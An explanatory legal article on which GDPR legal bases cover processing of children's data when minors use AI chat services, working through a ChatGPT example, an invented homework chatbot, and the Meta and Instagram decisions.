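# Legal basis for processing children's personal data under the GDPR when minors use an AI service

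## What the GDPR requires when minors use an AI chat service

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's general law on information about people. It has applied since May 2018, and its central rule is that an organisation may process personal data only if at least one of six legal bases covers the processing. An AI chat service such as ChatGPT processes personal data whenever someone types into it. If that person is a minor (here, anyone under 18), the provider chooses from the same six bases, but under extra conditions.

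Many minors use AI chat services. EU Kids Online (2026), a research network that surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 European countries, found that about two-thirds regularly use AI tools, a category that includes more than chatbots. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey in France in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they use general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. Parents put the figure at 26%. A provider whose terms require users to be at least 13, as ChatGPT's do, should therefore still expect to hold data about 12-year-olds.

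Some of what young people type is private. In the French survey, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI said they confide in it. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that nearly one in two respondents had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, though that survey included many adults, up to age 25.

### One message from a 14-year-old

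Suppose a 14-year-old in Lyon opens a free ChatGPT account. She writes that she has skipped lunch at school for two weeks because a classmate, whom she names, makes fun of her, and she asks how to tell her mother. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) has enough detail to trace what happens to this information.

An AI chat service collects personal data about a child before she asks anything. To open an account, she gives her name, contact details and date of birth. Her browser sends her IP address, the device type and the time of the request, and OpenAI estimates her location from the IP address. Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and an online identifier can be enough to make someone identifiable. The GDPR can therefore apply even when a child uses a chatbot without logging in.

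The message adds information about three people: the girl, her classmate and her mother. The part about not eating may also count as health data, which is subject to stricter rules. The girl breaks no data protection rule by naming her classmate, because the GDPR exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities. But under Recital 18, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities.

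The conversation then stays in her history until she deletes it. OpenAI removes it within 30 days of deletion, unless it needs to keep the data longer for security or legal reasons. Storage counts as processing under the GDPR, so OpenAI needs a legal basis for as long as it stores the chat, even if nobody opens it again.

OpenAI monitors content for misuse and estimates users' ages to give them what it calls an age-appropriate experience. If the girl and a parent have linked their accounts, the parent may receive an alert when OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. OpenAI may also use her content to improve its models if the training setting is on or if she gives feedback on an answer. She can opt out. Deleting the chat later does not remove text that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from her account.

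The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, is responsible for meeting these requirements. OpenAI names its Dublin company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the controller for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland. Hosting firms and other suppliers that handle the data on the controller's instructions are processors, which have their own duties but do not choose the purposes. These roles can change when a child uses the same model through another service. OpenAI's policy does not cover content it processes on behalf of business customers, so if a homework app runs on OpenAI's models, the app's maker will usually be the controller and the company whose legal basis matters.

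### The six legal bases

Article 6(1) allows processing in these cases:

- (a) Consent: the person has agreed to the processing for one or more specific purposes.
- (b) Contract: the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps that the person requests before entering one.
- (c) Legal obligation: the controller needs to process the data to comply with EU or national law.
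- (d) Vital interests: the processing is necessary to protect an interest essential to someone's life.
- (e) Public task: the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority.
- (f) Legitimate interests: the controller or a third party has a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the person's interests and rights do not override it.

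Article 6 of the GDPR lists the legal bases for processing as alternatives and ranks none above the others. Consent is the best known, but a provider that can validly rely on a contract to answer a prompt does not also need consent. The choice of basis affects the user. For example, she can withdraw consent at any time, and she has a right to object if the provider relies on legitimate interests instead.

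A controller must choose a legal basis for each purpose before processing starts. Article 5(1)(b) permits collection only for specified and explicit purposes, and Article 13(1)(c) requires the controller to tell people those purposes and the legal basis when it obtains their data. Where processing is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 also requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of the risks, before the processing begins.

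For the message from Lyon, OpenAI lists the following bases:

| Purpose | Basis in OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|
| Answering the prompt | Contract |
| Monitoring content for misuse | Legal obligation where one exists, otherwise legitimate interests |
| Estimating the user's age | Legal obligation where one exists, otherwise legitimate interests |
| Alerting a parent with a linked account | Vital interests |
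| Training models on chats | Legitimate interests |
| Personalising ads | Consent |
| Showing generic ads | Legitimate interests |

A sentence typed by a user can thus fall under four or five legal bases at once, depending on what the company does with it. Except for age estimation and parental alerts, the list treats a 14-year-old the same as an adult, although the balancing test for legitimate interests may come out differently for each. For monitoring, the list gives alternative bases, so a parent who reads it cannot tell which law, if any, obliges OpenAI to scan a given chat.

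Regulators have divided the processing in a similar way. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree guidelines and settle disputes, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. Its report, which the law firm William Fry says gives "preliminary views", split the processing into stages. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* lists these as collecting training data, pre-processing it, training, prompts and outputs, and training on prompts. The girl's message belongs to the last two stages, and a legal basis for answering her does not automatically cover training on what she wrote.

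If a controller wants to use personal data for a new purpose without consent or a specific law allowing it, Article 6(4) requires it to check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and the safeguards in place. Under Recital 50, compatible reuse needs no separate legal basis. For a child's account of skipped meals, both the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the child weigh against compatibility.

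### What a legal basis does not excuse

A provider with a valid legal basis can still break the law. Article 5 also requires fairness, transparency, accuracy, security, limits on how long a controller keeps data, and data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than the purpose needs. A chatbot that made a child give her school's name before answering a question about fractions would breach the minimisation requirement, even if the provider had a valid contract with her. The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the burden of proof does not fall on the child or her parents.

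Global Relay reports that the ChatGPT taskforce interpreted the GDPR's fairness principle to mean that a provider may not shift its own risks onto users and must assume they will eventually enter personal data. A clause in the terms telling users to keep private matters out of the chat is therefore a weak defence, especially when the user is 14 and the product is designed to encourage conversation.

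### What the law provides for children, and what it leaves out

Under Recital 38 of the GDPR, children "merit specific protection" because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights. This protection should apply in particular to marketing, the creation of personality or user profiles, and the collection of children's data through services offered directly to them. Recitals help interpret the articles but create no duties by themselves. Still, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and adapts to the user comes fairly close to the profiling covered by the recital.

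Three of the GDPR's binding articles give that protection more definite form:

- Article 6(1)(f) tells a controller relying on legitimate interests to take particular care "where the data subject is a child". It does not forbid the basis for children, but it makes the balance harder to win.
- Article 8 applies when the basis is consent and the provider offers an information society service directly to a child. That is a service normally provided for remuneration, at a distance, electronically and at the user's request, and most consumer chatbots are meant to fit the description. Below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16, a parent has to give or authorise the consent.
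- Article 12(1) requires clear and plain language, above all in information addressed to a child.

In their joint statement *Advancing the safety of children and the protection of their personal data* (2025), Ireland's media and data protection regulators, Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission, accept that parents can play a vital role but place the obligation to uphold children's rights on online services.

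The GDPR does not define "child" among the 26 definitions in Article 4. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, finds no consistent age across other EU law, although a European Commission recommendation defines a minor as anyone under 18. The usual reading of the GDPR follows the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and treats anyone under 18 as a child. On that reading, a 16-year-old who can consent alone is still a child when a provider weighs its legitimate interests. A provider that treats everyone above the ages in Article 8 as an adult has misread the law, because those ages only determine who may consent.

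The GDPR contains no general duty to verify users' ages. The only verification Article 8 mentions is that the controller must make "reasonable efforts" to check that the person consenting holds parental responsibility. Under Article 11, a controller does not even have to collect extra information to identify someone if the sole purpose is to comply with the GDPR. In practice, though, a provider needs some knowledge of its users' ages to apply Article 8 or weigh a child's interests, and no article prescribes how to get it. The EDPB's *Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) supports age checks only where they are proportionate, and calls for the least intrusive method. When the Board published that notice in January, it was still working on its guidelines on children's data.

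New legislation may close part of the gap. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act. Galissaire explains that it would let children under 13 use chatbots only through parental tools and would, by default, stop chatbots from carrying information from one conversation into the next. Meineck (2026) reports in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, thinks the proposal's age checks go too far. Until such a law takes effect, providers have to work with the GDPR's looser wording.

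### Who enforces the law, and against whom

Each EU country has an independent data protection authority that can investigate, order changes, ban processing and impose fines. The maximum fine for breaching the GDPR's principles or Article 6, including by processing data without a legal basis, is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching Article 8 is half that.

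Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the lead authority for a company active in several countries is the one in the country of its main EU establishment. Under Recital 36, the main establishment depends on where management actually takes the main decisions about processing, not on where the servers are. According to William Fry, OpenAI entered this system on 15 February 2024, when OpenAI Ireland Limited made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) its lead authority.

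The family in Lyon can still complain to the French authority, the CNIL. The complaint makes the CNIL an authority concerned, but the DPC leads the case. The DPC sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB issues a binding decision. It has done so in two disputes about children's data, on Instagram and TikTok, both over Irish cases. The EDPB's *Children* page lists both decisions and gives legal basis as one of the topics of the Instagram dispute.

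A company without an EU establishment has no lead authority and may have to answer to each national regulator separately. OpenAI had no such establishment before February 2024. The lack of a lead authority allowed Italy's regulator, the Garante, to bring its own cases over ChatGPT and the companion app Replika.

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR also applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, free or paid, or monitors their behaviour there. Having a website that people in the EU can open does not by itself count as offering them a service. Under Recital 23, there must be signs that the company intends to serve them, such as a local language or currency in which they can order, or a mention of European customers. An American company that sells French-language subscriptions to its companion app in euros would have trouble arguing that it did not intend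 to serve people in France.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has its own amendments, and a UK regulator enforces it outside the EU's one-stop shop. OpenAI publishes a single privacy policy for both areas but names its San Francisco company as controller for UK users. A 14-year-old using ChatGPT in Belfast therefore has a different controller and regulator from one in Dublin, and the laws that apply to them increasingly differ.

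## Choosing a legal basis for running the service

The GDPR requires a legal basis for each purpose of processing, so a provider first has to identify the purposes for which its service processes data. Fennel, an invented example, is a free homework chatbot that a small Dublin company offers in Ireland, Germany and Italy to anyone aged 13 or over. The company wants Fennel to answer questions, remember past chats and filter out dangerous content. It also wants to study how pupils use the app and fund it through advertising.

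Those labels are still too coarse. "Remembering past chats" covers the history that a pupil can reopen, the standing instructions she types (say, to explain things without algebra) and a profile of her weak spots that Fennel infers unprompted. "Analytics" covers both counting crashes and working out which pupils come back every evening. Automatically blocking an answer affects a child less than having an employee read the flagged chat. The company should split a purpose wherever the data, the people who see them or the consequences for the child differ.

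The company can then ask what the pupil would lose if each kind of processing stopped. If Fennel could not read her prompt, she would get no answer. Without the inferred profile, she would have to mention again that she struggles with fractions. Without ads, she would lose nothing as long as the company could still fund the service. The answers show which purposes might qualify as necessary for a contract, though they do not decide the legal basis.

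Where a contract covers several services, or parts of a service, that can run independently, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) requires a separate assessment of each. The Court also interprets every legal basis other than consent narrowly.

### What a contract covers

The leading case on contract as a legal basis is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the CJEU decided in July 2023. It began with a 2019 decision by Germany's competition authority. Meta was linking users' Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. It argued, among other things, that its contract with users made this necessary.

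The CJEU held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable for a purpose that is integral to the contractual obligation". The controller must be able to show how the main subject matter of the contract could not be achieved without the processing. Processing does not meet this test merely because the terms mention it or because it is useful. If a workable and less intrusive alternative exists, the controller cannot rely on contract as its legal basis.

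Meta's personalised content did not appear to be necessary for performing its contract with users. The Court accepted that users find it useful, but Meta could offer them an equivalent social network without it. The Court also did not see why Facebook needed data from Meta's other services, since people can use each service separately and sign up for each under its own agreement. It left the final decision on both points to the German court.

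Fennel's processing of a pupil's question easily passes the test, because no chatbot can reply to a prompt without processing it. Processing earlier messages in the conversation also passes, because the model can't interpret "now do the next one" without them. Standing instructions pass too, since the pupil has asked Fennel to follow them. The inferred profile probably fails, because Fennel can explain fractions without a profile of the pupil, just as Facebook can show an untailored feed.

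The company might respond by redefining the product as "a personal tutor that learns how you learn", which would make the profile part of the promised service. This could work for a paid course that follows a pupil through a school year. But changing the wording is not enough on its own, because the purpose of the contract also depends on what a reasonable user would understand it to be. A 13-year-old who opens a free app for help with one equation is hardly asking for a record of everything she gets wrong.

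### Whether a minor can make the contract

Contract has a further weakness as a legal basis when the user is a child. The EDPB's *Binding Decision 2/2022 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2022), which concerned children on Instagram, requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that a contract exists and is valid under national contract law. Article 8 of the GDPR sets the ages for consent to data processing, but Article 8(3) leaves national rules on the validity, formation and effect of children's contracts unchanged. A 14-year-old may therefore be old enough in her country to consent to data processing but too young to accept the terms of use on her own.

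The rules on minors' contracts differ considerably between Germany and Italy. Under the German Civil Code, a minor has limited capacity to make contracts from the age of seven. She can make a contract on her own if it brings her only a legal advantage. Other contracts take effect only if a parent agrees, either beforehand or afterwards, unless the minor fulfils them with her own pocket money. These rules are hard to apply to a free chatbot because the minor pays nothing but accepts terms that place duties on her.

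Under the Italian Civil Code, people generally gain capacity to contract at 18. A younger person's contract is voidable, meaning it stands until a court annuls it. A minor who only stated that she was an adult can still have the contract annulled, but one who hid her age through active deception cannot. A box labelled "I am over 18" therefore does little to protect the contract from annulment. Fennel's company would have a contract with a 14-year-old in Milan until a court annulled it, but might have none with a 14-year-old in Munich.

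Meta handled these differences on Instagram by relying on contract for children who had capacity under their national law and on legitimate interests for the rest. The German authorities said this circumvented the rules that protect children. Italy's regulator objected that the privacy policy available in Italy did not mention the applicable national law, so nobody could work out which basis covered an Italian child. Meta replied that data protection authorities have no power to judge whether a contract is valid.

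The EDPB restated that the contract must be valid, but it decided the case on necessity and left open whether the children's contracts were valid. It also declined to rule out Meta's fallback of relying on legitimate interests for children who cannot enter into a contract, saying this "does not seem impossible" if the processing meets all the conditions.

Legitimate interests is a sound fallback for answering a pupil's question. The company has an interest in providing the service, it needs the pupil's text to do so, and the pupil expects it to use the text because she typed it in for that purpose. But it would be a mistake to rely on legitimate interests for everything the contract would have covered for an adult. A parent's approval can also make the contract valid, but the company would then need some evidence that the parent gave it.

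### Legitimate interests in three steps

In November 2026, the EDPB adopted the final version of its guidance on legitimate interests, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), two years after the draft. The EDPB warns against treating legitimate interests as a last resort, but also against choosing this basis because it seems less demanding than the others. The controller must satisfy three conditions before the processing starts.

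A company relying on legitimate interests must first identify one, either its own or a third party's. The interest has to be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective", so a company can't use this basis to keep data just in case they turn out to be useful. In the Meta case, the CJEU accepted network security as a legitimate interest and thought that product improvement could be one. It rejected the general aim of sharing information with the police because that aim is unrelated to Meta's commercial activity. A company may still share such data where a law obliges it to. The German court had also listed "the fact that the user is a minor" as a possible justification, but the CJEU declined to rule on it because nobody had explained how a user's age could justify collecting the data.

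The processing must also be necessary for that interest. Under the EDPB guidelines, it is not necessary if the controller could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less. Fennel's company wants to know which exercises pupils abandon. It can count abandoned exercises without storing the conversations next to the pupils' names, so storing them together is not necessary.

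The last step is to weigh the company's interest against those of the user. Relevant factors include the scale of the processing, its effect on the user, the safeguards, and what the user could reasonably expect. The CJEU did this weighing itself for personalised advertising. It held that even though Facebook is free, its users cannot reasonably expect Meta to process their data for personalised ads without consent, so the interests of users, adults as well as children, override Meta's.

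Under Article 6(1)(f), users' interests can override the provider's, "in particular where the data subject is a child". In its Meta judgment, the CJEU doubted that product improvement could outweigh users' interests, given how much data Meta was processing and how little users expected it, "particularly in the case where that user is a child". A child's expectations also differ from an adult's. A 13-year-old may think of the chat as something like a notebook and not guess, as an adult might, that the app measures her behaviour.

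Ireland's DPC goes further in its guidance on children. JD Supra, a legal news service, quotes the DPC's position that children's interests "should always take precedence over the rights and interests of an organisation" that processes their data for commercial purposes. The DPC adds that it does not mean to prevent reliance on legitimate interests, although its position, read literally, would decide every balancing test against the company. The two statements are consistent if the child's interests prevail whenever they conflict with the company's, and if some processing creates no conflict. For example, blocking a message that explains how to hide an eating disorder serves both the company and the child, but measuring how late the child can be kept online serves only the company.

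*Contribution to the Public Consultation on EDPB Guidelines 1/2024*, by Fernandes, Sas and colleagues, proposed aligning the three conditions in the Board's draft with a children's rights impact assessment, to give the assessment more structure when children are involved. Such an impact assessment covers all of a child's rights, including education and access to information as well as privacy. This matters for a homework chatbot because a filter strict enough to refuse a biology question also harms the child.

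### How both bases failed on Instagram

The Instagram case remains the most detailed European ruling on these two bases for children's data. Instagram introduced business accounts in 2016, and users as young as 13 could switch to one. Until September 2019, anyone who switched had to provide an email address or phone number, which Instagram published on the profile. Instagram filled in the form in advance with the details from registration. For part of the period, the contact details also appeared in the source code of Instagram's web pages, where people without an account could read them.

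In its draft decision of December 2021, the DPC accepted both bases for some of the children. It reasoned that publishing contact details could be necessary for those who wanted customers to reach them, and that a child engaged in "well-considered professional activities" might not need protection from such publication. Authorities from six countries objected. The dispute went to the EDPB, which overruled the DPC in July 2022.

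In assessing contract as a legal basis, the EDPB considered what a child could have understood from Instagram's general terms, which contained nothing specific about business accounts. A child could not reasonably have expected those terms to lead to the publication of their phone number. Publication was also not integral to the service, since people could run a professional profile without it and customers could already send direct messages. Meta knew users' ages from registration and could have excluded children from this publication. Facebook's own security team had also said that the contact details did not need to be in the source code.

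Meta objected that the authorities treated its later decision to make publication optional as proof that compulsory publication had never been necessary. Companies could hesitate to fix a product if every fix became evidence against them. But the Board's reasoning did not depend on the later change, because direct messaging already existed while publication was compulsory.

The Board also rejected Meta's reliance on legitimate interests. Meta had cited its own interest in creating and maintaining "innovative products and features" that let minors express themselves and build community, and other users' interest in engaging with business accounts. The Board found these descriptions too vague to assess, but it still examined the other two conditions, necessity and the balance of interests. It did not count the benefit to the child when assessing necessity, because Article 6(1)(f) concerns the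 interests of the controller or a third party. An educational product such as Fennel therefore cannot show that its processing is necessary by arguing that it helps pupils learn. That benefit can count only as a positive effect in the balancing test.

The main risk the EDPB weighed was that dangerous adults could contact children directly. The children had received no proper warning and, before September 2019, could not opt out. The EDPB found that their interests prevailed. It reached the same conclusion for the period after September 2019, when Instagram told users more clearly that the details would be public and let them decline. An opt-out can decide a close case, but here the risk was high and Instagram still did not warn children about it. The German authorities had argued that the balance should protect child users in general and not depend on each child's technical or economic abilities.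 The EDPB did not adopt that as a rule, but it rejected the idea that a technically skilled child would have understood Instagram's wording.

The DPC then had to add a breach of Article 6(1) to its final decision. It fined Meta €405 million in September 2022, according to the case summary on Deceptive Patterns, a website about manipulative design. Mondaq's *Record fine imposed on Instagram owner Meta for GDPR infringement* reports that €20 million of this, about 5%, was for the missing legal basis. The rest was for other failures, such as unclear information and unsafe default settings.

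Publishing a child's phone number is very different from answering her homework question, so the outcome does not carry over directly to chatbots, though the same method of assessment applies. A provider that writes "to improve our services for young people" in its assessment repeats Meta's mistake at the first step by describing its interest too vaguely.

### When consent works, and when refusal costs too much

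Consent suits processing that a pupil can refuse while keeping the rest of the service. Fennel's inferred profile is a good candidate because pupils can still get answers without it. The company can leave the profile off by default, explain in two sentences what it would remember, and let pupils turn it on. For pupils below the age of digital consent, turning it on requires parental consent.

Consent is a poor legal basis for answering prompts. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and under Recital 42 of the GDPR it is not freely given if the person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. A chatbot cannot answer a user without processing her question, so asking for her consent suggests a choice that she does not have. Consent is also a poor basis for safety filtering, because users could switch the filter off by refusing consent, and those who most need it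 may be the ones who would do so.

Consent can also fail when the processing is optional in theory, whatever the size of the company. Suppose Fennel refuses to open an account unless the pupil agrees to behavioural analytics. Under Article 7(4), authorities must pay close attention when a service depends on consent to processing that it does not need, and this would be a clear example. If a teacher sets homework in the app, the pupil could lose a mark by refusing, even though the company imposes no penalty.

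Market power makes free consent harder to prove. In the operative part of the Meta judgment, reproduced in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2023), the Court treats a dominant position as an important factor in deciding whether consent was free, but not as a bar to it. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court accepted that a company may offer people who refuse consent an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". A paid alternative is less useful to a 13-year-old, who may have no bank card and would then have to ask a parent to pay.

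### Legal obligation and vital interests

A legal obligation counts as a legal basis only if the EU or national law behind it meets an objective of public interest and is proportionate to it, and the processing may go no further than strictly necessary. Keeping invoices for tax purposes is the standard example. In the Meta case, the CJEU told the German court to check whether any law required Meta to collect and store data in advance in case an authority later asked for it. An American statute or a general wish to cooperate with the police does not qualify. Fennel's company should name the relevant law and article in its records.

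The vital interests basis covers emergencies, so if a pupil tells Fennel that she has swallowed a box of tablets, the company may use her data to get help. This basis is much less suitable for scanning every chat in case such a message appears. The CJEU ruled it out in principle for the large-scale processing in the Meta case (operative part, FRA page). Fennel therefore needs another basis for the filter that detects emergencies, but can rely on vital interests to respond to them.

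Legitimate interests are the most likely basis for that filter. The Board's guidelines on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, accept this basis when platforms voluntarily search for illegal content. Businesses and other respondents welcomed this point, according to the consultation report the EDPB (2026) published in September. The guidelines support a chatbot's filter only by analogy, though, and much of what a filter for children should catch, such as encouragement to skip meals, is harmful but legal.

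### A worked example

Fennel's company could use the following plan for users aged 13 to 17. The plan is for an ordinary homework helper and assumes the company does not train models on any of the conversations, which would raise separate problems.

| Purpose | Legal basis | Why, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account and answering prompts | Contract where it is valid under national law, otherwise legitimate interests | Fennel cannot answer without the text; the notice explains which basis applies in each country |
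| Keeping a chat history that the pupil can reopen | Same as above | The history is a feature she uses; she can delete chats, and old ones expire |
| Following instructions that she has set | Same as above | She has asked for it |
| Inferring a profile of her weak spots | Consent | Off by default; refusing changes nothing else |
| Filtering messages for danger and abuse | Legitimate interests | Automatic first; staff see only flagged passages |
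| Getting help in an emergency | Vital interests | Only for a serious and immediate threat |
| Counting crashes and slow responses | Legitimate interests | Technical data only, with short retention |
| Studying how pupils use features | Legitimate interests, with an easy opt-out | Totals only, without names or conversation text |
| Showing ads unrelated to the pupil or her chat | Legitimate interests | Only if the necessity and balancing steps hold for minors |
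| Personalising ads | None | The company does not do it for minors |
| Keeping invoices for a paid version | Legal obligation | The records name the tax law |

Another careful lawyer might choose differently for some of these entries. A company could try legitimate interests for the inferred profile, but it would have to explain why a child should expect to be profiled, and Recital 38 singles out user profiles as an area where children need protection. Consent for personalised ads is also possible in theory, but the Digital Services Act already bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as such a platform, and Fennel's company would rather not take the legal risk.

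If Fennel stores or reads information on a pupil's phone for analytics, the EU's separate ePrivacy rules generally require consent, whatever its GDPR basis for analysing the data afterwards.

OpenAI's current European policy differs from this plan in several places. It puts providing, analysing and maintaining its services into one entry, with contract as the basis "where necessary". That entry includes analysing usage data to keep the service running and safe. Monitoring for outages is arguably necessary, but studying how people use ChatGPT is harder to justify as necessary, since the model can answer a prompt without it. Fennel's separate entries make its plan longer, but the company does not have to defend all of its analytics under the strict contract test.

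OpenAI divides personalisation much as Fennel does, but chooses a different basis. It relies on contract to follow a user's custom instructions and on legitimate interests to tailor features or suggest topics. The CJEU's doubts about product improvement do not rule out legitimate interests as a basis for topic suggestions, which are much less intrusive than Meta's tracking across the web. OpenAI would still have to show that the user's interests and rights do not override its own interests, for a 13-year-old as well as for an adult.

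OpenAI's position on ads changed during 2026. In June, Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported that the company would show ads in the EU only to users who had opted in, relying on consent rather than legitimate interests. By late August, OpenAI's policy no longer required consent for generic ads. Free users who refuse personalisation can keep using ChatGPT with generic ads or choose an ad-free version with additional limits. They therefore lose little by refusing, which helps OpenAI show that consent is freely given. But the generic ads can draw on the current chat. An ad that responds to a teenager's messages about skipped meals is not very generic, so Fennel's plan excludes the chat from ad selection.

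The two companies also deal differently with a minor's capacity to contract. Meta's arrangement in the Instagram case was more complicated, but it included a second basis for children who could not make a contract. OpenAI lists only contract as its basis for answering prompts and requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, a contract forms when a person accepts the terms or uses the service. For a 14-year-old in Munich, that clause cannot replace a parent's approval if German law requires it. Actual permission from her parent would solve the problem, but if OpenAI has only its rule that she must get permission, it may be unable to prove that a contract exists.

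### The records to keep

A table like Fennel's is only a summary. For each entry that relies on legitimate interests, the company also needs a legitimate interests assessment, which is a written account of the interest, the necessity and the balance. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), includes the words about children in its definition of this assessment, so a document that discusses only "users" is incomplete when some of them are 13. The company should write the assessment before the processing starts and record which less intrusive options it considered and why it rejected them, since the DPC's failure to examine such options was one of the Board's main criticisms in the Instagram case.

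In its assessment of the safety filter, Fennel might explain that it wants to stop the chatbot from giving pupils dangerous advice, and that a list of banned words missed too many cases in testing. It would then describe what the filter scans, how often it flags innocent messages, and who can see the flagged messages and for how long. A regulator can check specific claims like these, but not a general statement such as "We take children's safety seriously".

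The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is broader. It describes the processing and its purposes, assesses whether they are necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to users, and sets out measures to address those risks. A new kind of service that stores children's conversations will usually be risky enough to require one. Where appropriate, the company must also seek the views of the people affected, here pupils and perhaps their parents. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before launch.

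One DPIA can cover all of Fennel, with the legitimate interests assessments attached. The company should add a note on minors' contractual capacity in each country, records of every consent and withdrawal, and dated copies of the privacy notice. It should review these documents when the product changes. For example, adding a voice mode would mean recording children, and perhaps other people in the room.

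The EDPB adopted a DPIA template in April 2026 and has promised one for legitimate interests assessments in its work programme for 2026 and 2027, which Europrivacy reposted. A template helps a small company avoid leaving something out, but the company still has to weigh its own interests against the children's.

Failing to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can lead to a larger fine than choosing the wrong legal basis. In the Instagram case, Italy's regulator pointed out that Meta had chosen not to carry out a DPIA. According to the EDPB, the DPC's draft decision proposed fines of €28 million to €45 million for each of two breaches of the DPIA duty, one for the published contact details and one for accounts that were public by default. Even the lower figure is more than the €20 million that Meta eventually had to pay for having no legal basis.

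## When a child can consent without a parent

In the plan for Fennel, only the profile of a pupil's weak spots rests on consent. Article 8 of the GDPR decides whether a 14-year-old can switch it on by herself. Many people take this article to set a minimum age for going online, but it only settles whose consent counts, and only if four conditions hold together:

- The legal basis is consent under Article 6(1)(a).
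- The service is an information society service.
- The provider offers the service directly to a child.
- The child is below the age of digital consent, which is 16 unless her country has chosen a lower age, down to 13.

If all these conditions are met, the processing is lawful only if a parent consents or authorises the child's consent. A child who has reached the required age can consent without a parent.

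### Providers that rely on another legal basis

Article 8 applies only when a provider relies on consent, because it begins "Where point (a) of Article 6(1) applies", and point (a) is consent. If Fennel's company answers a pupil's questions under a contract, Article 8 does not require parental consent, whatever the pupil's age. According to Bird & Bird's *Global Comparative Review*, a law firm's guide to children's rights online, a provider that relies on another basis has no duty under the GDPR to collect parental consent. Of the seven purposes OpenAI lists for a message like the one from Lyon, only personalised advertising depends on consent, so Article 8 applies to very little of what ChatGPT does with a teenager's data.

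This lets a company that finds parental consent expensive to obtain write "contract" in its privacy notice and admit children without asking their parents. In January 2024, Denmark raised its age of digital consent from 13 to 15, and in April the newspaper *Politiken* reported that Snapchat and TikTok refused to follow the new rule. Snapchat argued that its accounts did not rest on consent. The justice minister had to answer questions about this in parliament. In a draft speech, Justitsministeriet's *Udkast til tale* (2024), the minister conceded that many social networks create accounts under a contract, so the new age does not necessarily stop a child under 15 from joining. The minister also admitted that the law's distinction between a "yes" in a contract and a "yes" given as consent may sound odd.

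The minister replied to the critics that companies cannot pick whichever basis they like. In October 2023 the EDPB had decided that Meta could not use contract or legitimate interests for behavioural advertising. The minister acknowledged that this decision did not concern the opening of accounts, but the strict necessity test for contracts applies there too. National contract law may also require a parent's approval before any contract exists, for example for a 14-year-old in Munich.

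The reply is correct, but it won't reassure many parents. Article 8(2) requires a provider to make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed. Under contract law, the provider only risks having a contract that turns out to be invalid, and a company can operate for years despite that risk.

There is also a respectable case for using legal bases other than consent. *GDPR Implementation In Respect of Children's Data and Consent* (2018), from the industry-backed Centre for Information Policy Leadership, argues that they are sometimes more appropriate for children's data. A parent who clicks "agree" takes on responsibility for a product she cannot inspect, whereas a company relying on legitimate interests has to show that the child's interests do not override its own. The argument is stronger for a safety filter than for an optional profile, which a family can easily refuse.

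A provider has to keep to the legal basis it has chosen. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), a company that discovers that many users who consented were too young to do so cannot switch to legitimate interests to justify processing it has already done. It also may not ask for consent while relying on another basis, because a teenager who taps "no" would wrongly believe she had stopped the processing.

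### Which services are "offered directly to a child"

Most consumer chatbots, including free ones, are information society services. The definition covers services "normally provided for remuneration", but someone other than the user can pay. The CJEU held in *Papasavvas* (C-291/13) in 2014 that advertising income is enough. The exceptions are mostly services whose main component is provided offline. The Court treated Uber's app as part of a transport service, so a chatbot that helps passengers inside such an app could fall outside Article 8. Fennel's tutoring is provided entirely online, so Article 8 covers it.

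The words "directly to a child" are harder to apply. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership reads them as covering more than services offered "exclusively" to children, but not every service merely "made available" to them, so whether a service qualifies depends on context. Fennel, a homework app for pupils, clearly qualifies. ChatGPT is open to everyone aged 13 or over, and a provider that invites 13-year-olds in its terms can hardly deny that it offers them the service, even if most of its users are adults. But if a school buys Fennel and assigns it to a class, the company is arguably offering the app to the school rather than directly to the children.

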